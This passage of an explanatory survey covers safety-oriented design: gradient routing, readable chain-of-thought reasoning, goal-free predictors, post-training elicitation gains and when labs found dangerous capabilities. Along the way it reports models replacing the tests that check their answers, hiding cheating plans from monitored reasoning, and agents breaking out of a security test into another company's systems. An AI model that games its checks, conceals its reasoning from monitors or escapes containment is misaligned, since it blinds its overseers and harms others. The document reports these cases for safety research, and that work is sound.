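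Restoring the model's knowledge of biology by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same amount as for the more strictly filtered model. An attacker would therefore need about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained (3.7 percent of 3.7 billion tokens). A model whose biology knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training needed only 13 million tokens. But Shilov and colleagues measured only text prediction, because models this small cannot give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge.

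### Removable modules in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with up to 5 billion parameters. In each layer, they put a small module for each restricted subject next to the main block. The layer's output is

h(out) = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h(in))

where *E₁* is the main block, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The main block is always on. Their four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. A developer can turn on any combination of four modules, so one training run gives 2⁴, or 16, versions of the model. Filtering would need a separate run for each version.

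The separation is deliberately incomplete. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, text on a restricted subject always updated that subject's module and also updated the main block about half the time. Updating the main block more often makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but the model also retains more of that ability when the module is off.

Roland and colleagues scored each model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted the same text equally well. When they labelled only half the training data, the filtered model scored 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, and the routed model scored 0.60. The routed model predicted text on virology and the other removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model that was 60 percent of the way through training. That is far from ignorance of those subjects, although much of the score probably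 reflects a general command of English and technical prose, which no method could remove without ruining the model.

With complete labels, the routed models closely matched the filtered ones from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As both kinds grew, they fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on general text. The evidence is weakest for the largest models, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. The largest routed model also did unexpectedly well on the subject it was meant to keep, which the researchers attribute to training settings that interacted with scale. They tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens and expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the removed ability.

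The weakest assumption in the case for routing is that a hazard consists of knowledge a developer can separate from everything else. Roland and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. They also do not know whether the separation would survive post-training.

### Routing behaviour during reinforcement learning

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested the idea in post-training, on a behaviour instead of a subject. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model number puzzles it could solve honestly or by cheating, for example by replacing the test that checked its answer. Their automated monitor recognised only one of three ways to cheat. When they penalised the cheating the monitor caught, the model stopped using that method but cheated in another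 way on about 26 percent of attempts.

They then left the reward unchanged and routed the detected cheating to reserved parameters. After they removed those parameters, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the task that did not allow cheating, the model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than at the start.

This experiment doesn't show that reserved parameters would absorb misbehaviour the developer cannot detect, because the other kinds of cheating hardly appeared during training. The model was already earning full reward from the kind the monitor could detect. In some smaller experiments, undetected cheating did occur throughout training and routing still reduced it, but the researchers are unsure why. Shilov and colleagues had found that unlabelled Spanish mostly updated the reserved parameters, as expected if absorption occurs. Ward and colleagues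 looked for a similar pattern but did not find a strong one. They warn that their method can fail when undetected cheating has too little in common with the detected kind.

### Whether routing removes the hazard

Whether routing counts as inherent safety depends on what the developer does with the reserved parameters. If the developer deletes them before releasing the weights, users cannot turn them back on. If the developer keeps them and activates them for approved customers, the hazard is isolated but still exists on the developer's servers, and the access rules are an add-on safeguard.

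Shilov and colleagues expect that even after deletion, a user could supply the missing information in a prompt, as users can with a filtered model.

### Keeping reasoning in readable text

Many current models write out a chain of thought, which people or other models can read for signs of a harmful plan. Architecture partly determines how much of a model's reasoning appears there.

An ordinary transformer with 100 layers performs at most 100 successive steps of computation before it produces a token. To carry out a longer sequence, it has to write intermediate results as tokens and read them back in. Each token carries little information. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one token can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits.

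Some researchers have built models that feed an internal vector back in instead of a token. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, none of which has to be readable. Other designs run the same layers several times before writing anything. Both approaches can make a model more capable for its size, and both let it do more computation without producing readable text. *Opaque serial depth* is the longest sequence of steps a model can perform without passing through readable text, and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) addresses how to measure it. A developer can work out much of this from the design before training begins.

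*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for protecting readable reasoning because monitoring it is imperfect but valuable, and developers could easily lose the opportunity. The position paper's authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) says the opportunity could be lost through changes to the rewards in reinforcement learning or a move to architectures that reason in hidden states. It also cites earlier work that found that sufficiently difficult tasks force models to put their reasoning into words.

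OpenAI had already demonstrated the danger of using rewards to shape a model's reasoning. When its researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, the model learned to leave the plans out of its reasoning and kept cheating, according to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*. OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model's work in training, so they cannot reward reasoning for looking harmless. A developer can adopt this rule without forecasting what the model will be able to do.

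### The decline in readability with GPT-6 Astra

The practice alone did not preserve readability. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged in the system card, its published safety report on the model, that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card's statement that the chain of thought contained less "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior". According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has since said that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even harder to monitor in some tests.

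It is unclear how much of the decline came from architecture. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo "piensa" la IA* (2026) describes a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had built Astra partly with a technique that increases ability but hides reasoning. Pachocki called the report confused but did not give details. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that a later OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to Astra linked the loss of readability to growing capability, architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. Because all of these changed over the same period, comparing the models cannot show how readable Astra would have been with a different architecture.

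Growing capability is the most troubling of these causes because it undermines the argument from difficult tasks. A problem that forces a weak model to write out ten steps may take a stronger model only one pass, even if both have the same number of layers. Limiting opaque serial depth restricts how many steps a model can take without writing them out, but not how much it can accomplish in each one. Some of the forcing effect still seems to remain, though. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra could not yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems.

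Two further findings suggest that the decline is not a total loss. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over what they wrote were no better at evading monitors, so the company regards such control as an indirect sign of risk. Written reasoning also helped investigators after OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infobae reports that Greenblatt, who led an outside inquiry into the attack, said the inquiry would have been much harder without the chain-of-thought transcripts.

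Developers can still gain some readability by using more computation. Earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matches a more powerful one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but each answer takes longer and costs more. A company that serves millions of requests therefore has a strong commercial reason to choose the more powerful model with the short chain.

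Readable reasoning does not remove any hazard, because a model that has it can still do everything it could do otherwise. It is like the strong-smelling compound that gas companies add to natural gas, which helps people notice leaks but leaves the gas as flammable as before. The developer's design choice determines whether there will be readable reasoning to monitor later. Monitoring also depends on someone reading the transcripts and acting on them, and it offers little protection once the weights are public, since the people running the model may not want to monitor it.

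### Systems that predict without pursuing goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a more radical change in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an AI system becomes dangerous by itself when it combines intelligence, goals and the means to act. They would keep the intelligence, which developers want, but leave out the goals and restrict the means to act. The resulting system, which they call a Scientist AI, would explain observations and answer questions without any preference about what people did with the answers.

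The proposed system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference system answers questions by averaging over those theories in proportion to their probability:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) · P(theory | data)

The averaging matters most when the system is uncertain. Suppose a proposed action might cause serious harm. Under one theory, which has a probability of 0.90, the chance of harm is 0.001. Under a rival theory, which has a probability of 0.10, it is 0.30. The averaged estimate is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.30, or about 3 percent, while a system that relied only on the more probable theory would estimate 0.1 percent. If the operator blocks any action with more than a 1 percent chance of harm, only the averaging system would block this one. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI this way as a check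 on other AI agents.

An ordinary language model also starts out as a predictor, but because it learns to continue text written by people with goals, it can learn to imitate someone pursuing a goal. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why a person wrote a sentence. Bengio and colleagues also argue that more computation should make their system safer, because its answers would move closer to the correct probabilities, and a hidden aim could not influence answers that matched them.

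This argument is strongest for a system that calculates the probabilities exactly. No computer can consider every theory about the world, so a real Scientist AI would use a neural network to approximate the average. Developers would need evidence that the network's errors were harmless and did not happen to favour some outcome. The 2025 paper offers a theoretical argument and a research plan, but no trained Scientist AI. A convincing experiment would compare a Scientist AI with an ordinary model of similar ability and look for goal-directed behaviour in both, including after fine-tuning.

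### Turning a predictor into an agent

A more practical objection is that users can supply the missing goal. Suppose someone wants to break into a company's network and has access to an accurate predictor. They write a short program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the next command most likely to lead to access, runs that command, and adds the result to the next query. The predictor only answers questions, but together with the program it pursues a goal. The program is a simple scaffold, and scaffolds already add abilities to existing models.

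Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* says of AI tools in general, "It is not an agent? We can and will make it an agent." He expects competition to push companies to give AI systems more autonomy and to remove people who slow them down. The history of language models supports him. Base models are trained to predict text, and companies have routinely turned them into agents through post-training and scaffolds.

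Supporters of the design can reply that the user's goal would at least be known. If the predictor has no aims of its own, an agent built around it should pursue only what the program specifies, which would remove one of the main fears about advanced AI. But a specified goal can itself be harmful, or can lead to harmful steps that the user did not foresee. The operator could have the Scientist AI estimate the harm from each answer and withhold dangerous ones, but this is an add-on safeguard that anyone with the weights could remove.

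The design therefore addresses hazards that come from a system's own goals but does little to prevent misuse. A predictor with enough knowledge of pathogens to help a vaccine researcher could also help an attacker, even if it has no goals of its own.

### What each choice requires in advance

The three designs differ in how much a developer must know about a hazard before training.

| Question | Routing | Readable reasoning | Prediction without goals |
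|---|---|---|---|
| Does the hazard exist? | The developer must name the subject | Can stay open | Specific abilities can stay open |
| What produces it? | Examples of the source text, though not all of it | Can stay open | The danger must come from the system's own goals |
| At what scale does it appear? | Can stay open, but tests of removing knowledge stop at 5 billion parameters | How much the model can do without writing | Whether its predictions remain reliable at that scale |
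| Does the change remove it? | Testable by deleting the parameters and fine-tuning | No, it only keeps some of it visible | Unproven, and a scaffold can supply a goal |

Readable reasoning is the easiest architecture choice to justify when a developer does not know which dangerous capability will appear. It works to some extent for any ability that requires long reasoning, and the developer can tell before training whether a design gives it up. The case for a Scientist AI also does not require predicting particular abilities, but it depends on a theory of where danger comes from and on a system that developers would still have to build and test.

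Routing needs the most specific knowledge, but it eases the Collingridge dilemma by letting developers decide what to remove after training, which filtering does not. To filter out virology, a developer has to decide before training that the model should not have it. A developer who routes virology to its own module still has to name the subject by then, but can test the trained model with the module on and off before deciding whether to delete it. The developer can then keep a harmless module at no extra cost or remove a dangerous one without paying for another training run.

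## Elicitation studies: how much ability appears after training

Testing a routed model with its module on and off shows only the abilities that testers manage to elicit, so they can't tell whether the module contains others. A limit on scale chosen before training has the same problem over a longer period, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after training ends.

### Why a base model scores below its ability

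A base model continues text, so if a tester gives it a chemistry question, it may write a second question, as an exam paper would, instead of an answer. It then scores zero, even if its parameters hold everything it needs to answer. Pachocki, in the post that gave OpenAI's perplexity figures, distinguishes creating a model in pretraining from the later "targeted elicitation" of its abilities. OpenAI's work on eliciting step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 led to its reasoning models, a large gain that doesn't show up in perplexity.

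*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to improve a model after training. Prompting requires the fewest resources because it changes only the input. A few solved examples show the model what an answer looks like, and an instruction to think step by step lets it write down intermediate results and use them.

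Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, usually for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. In one experiment from the survey, models wrote their own programming puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the correct ones. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own attempts, and it can teach a model to reason productively for much longer.

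Tools can give a trained model abilities that its parameters lack. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Another research group connected GPT-4 to the web and laboratory robots, and the resulting system planned and carried out the synthesis of several chemicals.

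A scaffold organises many calls to the model. The survey describes one that has the model propose several next steps, test each one and return to the most promising. With it, GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 on a set of programming problems. Testing a model without a scaffold can miss such gains entirely. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained models to match a scaffolded model without using the scaffold. Models of the same size fell short, although larger ones, or ones allowed to reason for longer, could narrow or close the gap. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes strong models writing scaffolds for weaker ones, so an existing model can become more capable when a different company releases a better one.

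Finally, a user can use more computation on each answer, either in one long attempt or in many short ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.05, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. Repeated attempts help only a user who can recognise a success, which is easy when a program must pass a test but hard for a medical diagnosis.

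### Compute-equivalent gain

A tool might add 10 points on a mathematics test while a scaffold adds 10 points on a reading test, and nobody can tell from this which matters more. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into the extra training computation that would have produced it:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here *C* is the computation used to train the enhanced model, and *C′* is the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to get the same score. If a model trained with 1 unit of computation scores 55 percent with a tool, and a model without the tool needs 5 units to get the same score, the gain is 5.

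The study used scores from published papers instead of new experiments, and these often gave only a lower limit on the gain. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model that generated 100 solutions and had a second model pick the best outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that did not use this method. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the method's gain was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 26 times.

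In other cases they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of computation. One group improved its checking model by having people mark every step of a solution, which raised the score on a mathematics test by 8 points. Increasing pretraining computation about 200-fold had raised the score by 20 points, so the 8-point gain was equivalent to increasing pretraining computation by a factor of 200^(8/20), or roughly 8.

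| Enhancement | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Search scaffold | More than 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
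| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance as much as multiplying training computation by more than 5, and some as much as multiplying it by more than 20. Davidson and colleagues did not put much confidence in any single estimate. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does well. A very large gain may also mean only that extra training hardly helps on that test. For example, the straight-line method gave a 1.2 million-fold gain for one combination of fine-tuning and voting among answers. The measure also can't be applied to many agents, because a bare model of any size cannot browse the web, so there is no *C′* to estimate.

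### What reasoning models added

The survey appeared before OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied the same measure to OpenAI's reasoning models. Epoch fitted a curve relating pretraining computation to test scores for OpenAI's models, then found how much computation the curve matched to o1's score. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, this was about 9 times the computation used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

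Across several models and tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Reasoning training had probably added less than 20 percent to the cost of training. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Epoch calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because outsiders have to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from.

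Part of the gain came from training and part from the longer answers. Epoch could separate the two for one Anthropic model because users could run it with or without extended thinking, and found that each contributed about half. In *How well does RL scale* (2025), Toby Ord attributes most of the improvement to longer thinking. In his example, reinforcement learning raised the score somewhat at a fixed length, but it helped more by letting the model make good use of a chain of thought about 30 times as long.

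Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that 10 times as much reinforcement learning gives the same improvement as 3 times as much thinking. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning also raises the level of performance at which longer thinking stops helping, so an older model could not catch up however long it ran. If that is right, letting a model think at length about each answer does not replace testing it again after further training.

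### How test scores depend on the budget

*More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that leading models could complete longer cybersecurity tasks when testers let them use more tokens, without any change to the models' parameters. The institute measured what it calls the 80 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes four times out of five. The horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

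Models solved about 8 percent of the cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In an earlier AISI study of simulated attacks on computer networks, performance kept improving up to 100 million tokens, and the operator needed no special skill to get the improvement. Success rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. On a set of health questions, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps little where a model gets no clear feedback on its work.

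Newer models also gained more than older ones from a larger token budget. Time horizons grew about 60 percent faster over the past year when measured with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing generations of models over a wide range of matched budgets, because a single low budget can hide much of the difference between them.

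### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the same model on the same day, 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

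| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot see, and replaces older material in long histories with a summary (compaction). The model therefore doesn't have to work out the game again on every turn, so the better results also cost less. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

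OpenAI had described this effect two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After each action, the official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had trained the model to work with its earlier reasoning available, so the official harness tested it under unfamiliar conditions.

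ARC Prize still treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter uses features that each company designs for its own models. According to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the technology news site TNW, many reports, including one on TNW itself, missed this distinction and compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent in the Standard harness.

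Someone ranking models should use the Standard score, but a hazard assessment should use the higher one, because a person trying to misuse a model has no reason to choose the harness that makes it weaker. A developer who had tested only with the Standard harness would have wrongly concluded that Astra fails more than a third of the tasks it can complete.

### Unsolved problems and a fixed budget

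An ordinary benchmark can't show how much more ability elicitation might bring out once a model scores close to 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a much harder test of 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

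A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch then let Astra try again with larger budgets and varying agent setups, and it solved 5 across all attempts. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

A pricing error in the benchmark run shows the effect of a larger budget more cleanly than the later attempts do. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra's prices were not yet public, so their software charged it at an older model's rates, which were about half the real ones. Attempts that reached the supposed $300 limit had used between $545 and $572. Under that larger budget, Astra solved a third conjecture for $405, though Adamczewski and Bloom removed this solution from the official score. Nearly doubling the budget therefore raised the number of solved conjectures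 from 2 to 3.

Astra solved two of the conjectures in only one of three attempts, so a single attempt could easily have missed them. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. More spending clearly helped, but most of these problems were out of reach at the budgets Epoch tried. Requiring proofs in Lean may also hide some ability, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to formalise it. The 18-page proof of an earlier AI result took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise.

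According to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Epoch lists outside solutions for context and because later models may learn them from their training data. The count combines Epoch's own runs with other people's work, whether or not they used AI, so it doesn't measure how much ability extra spending adds to a given model.

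### Lowering a limit to allow for later gains

Suppose a developer wants to keep a model below the level at which some hazard appears, and tests show that plainly used models reach it at *C*(hazard) units of training computation. If the developer expects later enhancements with gains of *g₁*, *g₂* and so on, and these gains multiply, the limit should be

C(limit) = C(hazard) / (g₁ · g₂ · … · gₙ)

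If a hazard appears at 10²⁶ operations and one later method gives a fivefold gain, the limit is 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Two independent fivefold gains lower it to 4 × 10²⁴, and three lower it to 8 × 10²³. The developer then has to release a model much weaker than current tests would allow, to guard against methods that may not exist yet.

An enhancement's gain often changes when others are present, but the multiplication assumes that it stays the same. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish when several enhancements help with the same task. They describe a programming system whose developers made six changes one after another. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent overall, but three of the changes lowered it slightly. If two methods each have a gain of 5 alone, but the second gives a gain of only 2 once the first is in place, the combined gain is 10 rather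 than 25, and a limit at one twenty-fifth is stricter than necessary.

Two elicitation methods can work against each other. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), a reasoning model performed worse with a scaffold that repeated the deliberation it already does. Another scaffold that divided the work into separate phases helped a reasoning model but lowered the performance of GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model, on all eight questions.

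The assumption can also produce dangerous underestimates. Extra thinking time helps little when a model loses track of its reasoning after a page, but reinforcement learning makes that time useful. A developer who measured the gain from each separately and multiplied them would get too low a figure for the two together.

Gains also vary with model size. Step-by-step prompting tends to help larger models more, while the scaffolds in *AI4AI at Test-Time* helped the weaker of two models more. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites analyses in which the exchange rate between training computation and computation per answer varied with model size and task difficulty. A gain of 5 for a small model on an easy test may therefore be 2 or 20 for a large model on a dangerous task.

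### Carrying a margin forward

A developer can reply that elicitation gains are measurable on existing models. It can measure the combined effect of all the methods known today, add an allowance for improvements, and use the total as a safety margin for the next model. Measuring the methods together also avoids having to assume that their effects are independent. Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer of this sort, in which protective measures start at a lower level of ability than the one that causes concern. In 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if its model succeeded at least 10 percent of the time, and treated a threshold as reached when the model passed half the tasks.

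The reply works well for a method that developers already use. In *The Art of Scaling RL Compute for LLMs*, researchers fitted a curve to roughly the first 1,500 hours of processor time in a reinforcement-learning run and used it to forecast the results of longer training. The forecasts matched runs of up to 100,000 hours. A developer planning to repeat a familiar recipe on a somewhat larger model could set a margin this way with some confidence.

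Reasoning models are a harder test because they arrived after the first survey of gains. Suppose that a developer had read the survey at the end of 2023 and chosen a margin of 20, near the top of the survey's usual range. Epoch's central estimate of the gain from the first reasoning models is 10, which falls within that margin, though the upper end of Epoch's range does not. But a gain of 10 would have left room for only another factor of 2, so adding a scaffold worth a factor of 5 would have exceeded the margin if the two gains were independent.

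The method then kept improving. Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold, while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his conversion rates, a millionfold increase is equivalent to roughly 100 times the pretraining computation. The rates rest on a handful of charts, mostly for mathematics tests, and could be far off. If they are right, a 20-fold margin became too small within two years, and nobody could have corrected it by measuring 2023 methods more carefully.

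Ord expects this source of easy gains to run out, now that reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training budgets. That would make the next margin easier to set, unless another new method appears. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that companies frequently find algorithmic improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and every once in a while 10. Ten independent improvements of 1.2 multiply to about 6, a gain one could predict reasonably well from past experience. The occasional factor of 10 matters more for safety, but an average over recent years may not include one.

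A high cost per answer gives some protection at first, since few people will spend thousands of dollars on one attempt at a dangerous task. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls fast, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out in reply to Ord. A safety margin that ignores expensive methods will therefore become too small as they get cheaper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only 25 percent for its account of later enhancements. It asked for the forecasts behind the developer's safety buffer and an explanation of how the buffer allows for reasoning models, which often improve when users spend more on each answer.

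The required margin also depends on who will hold the weights. A company that keeps them can repeat its tests whenever a new method appears, and restrict the model if necessary, so its margin has to last only until the next test. A company that releases them has to choose one margin that covers every method invented while the model remains in use.

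## Frontier model records: when dangerous capabilities were found

Restricting a dangerous model helps only if tests find the danger early enough. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough in system cards and other statements to show when they found several dangerous capabilities. Both companies named biology and cybersecurity as areas of danger years before their models were much use to an attacker, so we can compare what they expected with what they found.

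### Eight findings and their dates

| Case | Date | Stage of discovery | Anticipated | Not anticipated, or still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology | May 2025 | Before release | The kind of help to test for | Whether the model could give it |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | July 2025 | Before release | That OpenAI's models were nearing its "High" level | How much the system would help a novice |
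| OpenAI's first "High" cyber model | February 2026 | Before release | That new models might be High | How soon the next level would follow |
| Claude Mythos Preview, cyber | February to April 2026 | General strength in training, cyber ability in later tests | Rising cyber skill | The size of the jump |
| OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, behavior | July 2026 | In internal use | Attempts to get around restrictions | A coordinated attack on another company |
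| GPT-6 Astra, cyber | 7 August to 1 September 2026 | In development | The "Critical" level as a category | Which model would reach it, and when |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, biology | September 2026 | Before release | Both of Anthropic's weapons thresholds | How much the model would speed up experts |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, behavior | September 2026 | After training, before release | Deception and overreach as things to test for | That it would do worse than its predecessor |

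No discovery in the table came before training. The closest were two warnings from OpenAI. In June 2025 it said its models were approaching its High level in biology. That December, the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk and was training them to respond safely to harmful requests, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025), a Bloomberg news item. The first model it treated as High in cybersecurity followed two months later. These forecasts about a series of models gave OpenAI time to prepare safeguards, but they did not identify a choice of data or architecture that would have kept the next model below the High level.

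Seven of the eight findings came before release but after the developer had a model to test, and so had already paid for pretraining.

### Biology: the date of a suspicion

OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical under its Preparedness Framework. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that the company first published the framework in December 2023, well before its models approached these levels in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology as a precaution, without firm evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

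Anthropic had been in a similar position two months earlier. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers trials with human participants, questioning by experts and long virology tasks. After these tests, the company still could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with biological weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards.

The date of a precautionary label shows when a company stopped being confident that a hazard was absent. An earlier, less thoroughly tested model may already have had the ability, or the labelled model may not have had it at all. Estimates of the scale at which a biological hazard appears could therefore be too high or too low if they rely on these dates.

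Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help a stronger group, such as a moderately funded team of experts, produce novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

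In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. It applied the CB-1 safeguards anyway, and concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Experts who questioned the model thought it was strong at combining published research but poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. In a separate trial, Anthropic asked people with biology doctorates to construct a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical shortcomings.

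The CB-2 answer also depended on how Anthropic read its own threshold. Anthropic concedes that, read very literally, many models already give expert teams "significant help" by making them more productive in general. It decided it had meant something more like constant access to a world-leading expert, and it expects to revise the wording. Anthropic had named this hazard in advance but was still working out how much help should count when it already had the model.

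For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic again treated the model as able to help with known weapons and again found that it fell short of CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, agrees with the conclusion but considers the evidence thin. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated test of RNA design had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so a larger token budget might have raised the model's score. Anthropic let outsiders check a version of the model for some other risks, but it has disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological findings.

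### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most of this evidence comes from written plans and expert opinion. The best direct evidence on whether models help beginners with hands-on laboratory work is a randomized trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran between June and August 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

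Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Together these tasks model the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

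| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The forecasts implied about 21 successes in the group with models and 9 in the group without them. Forecasters overestimated success in both groups, so they misjudged how hard the work was as well as how much the models would help.

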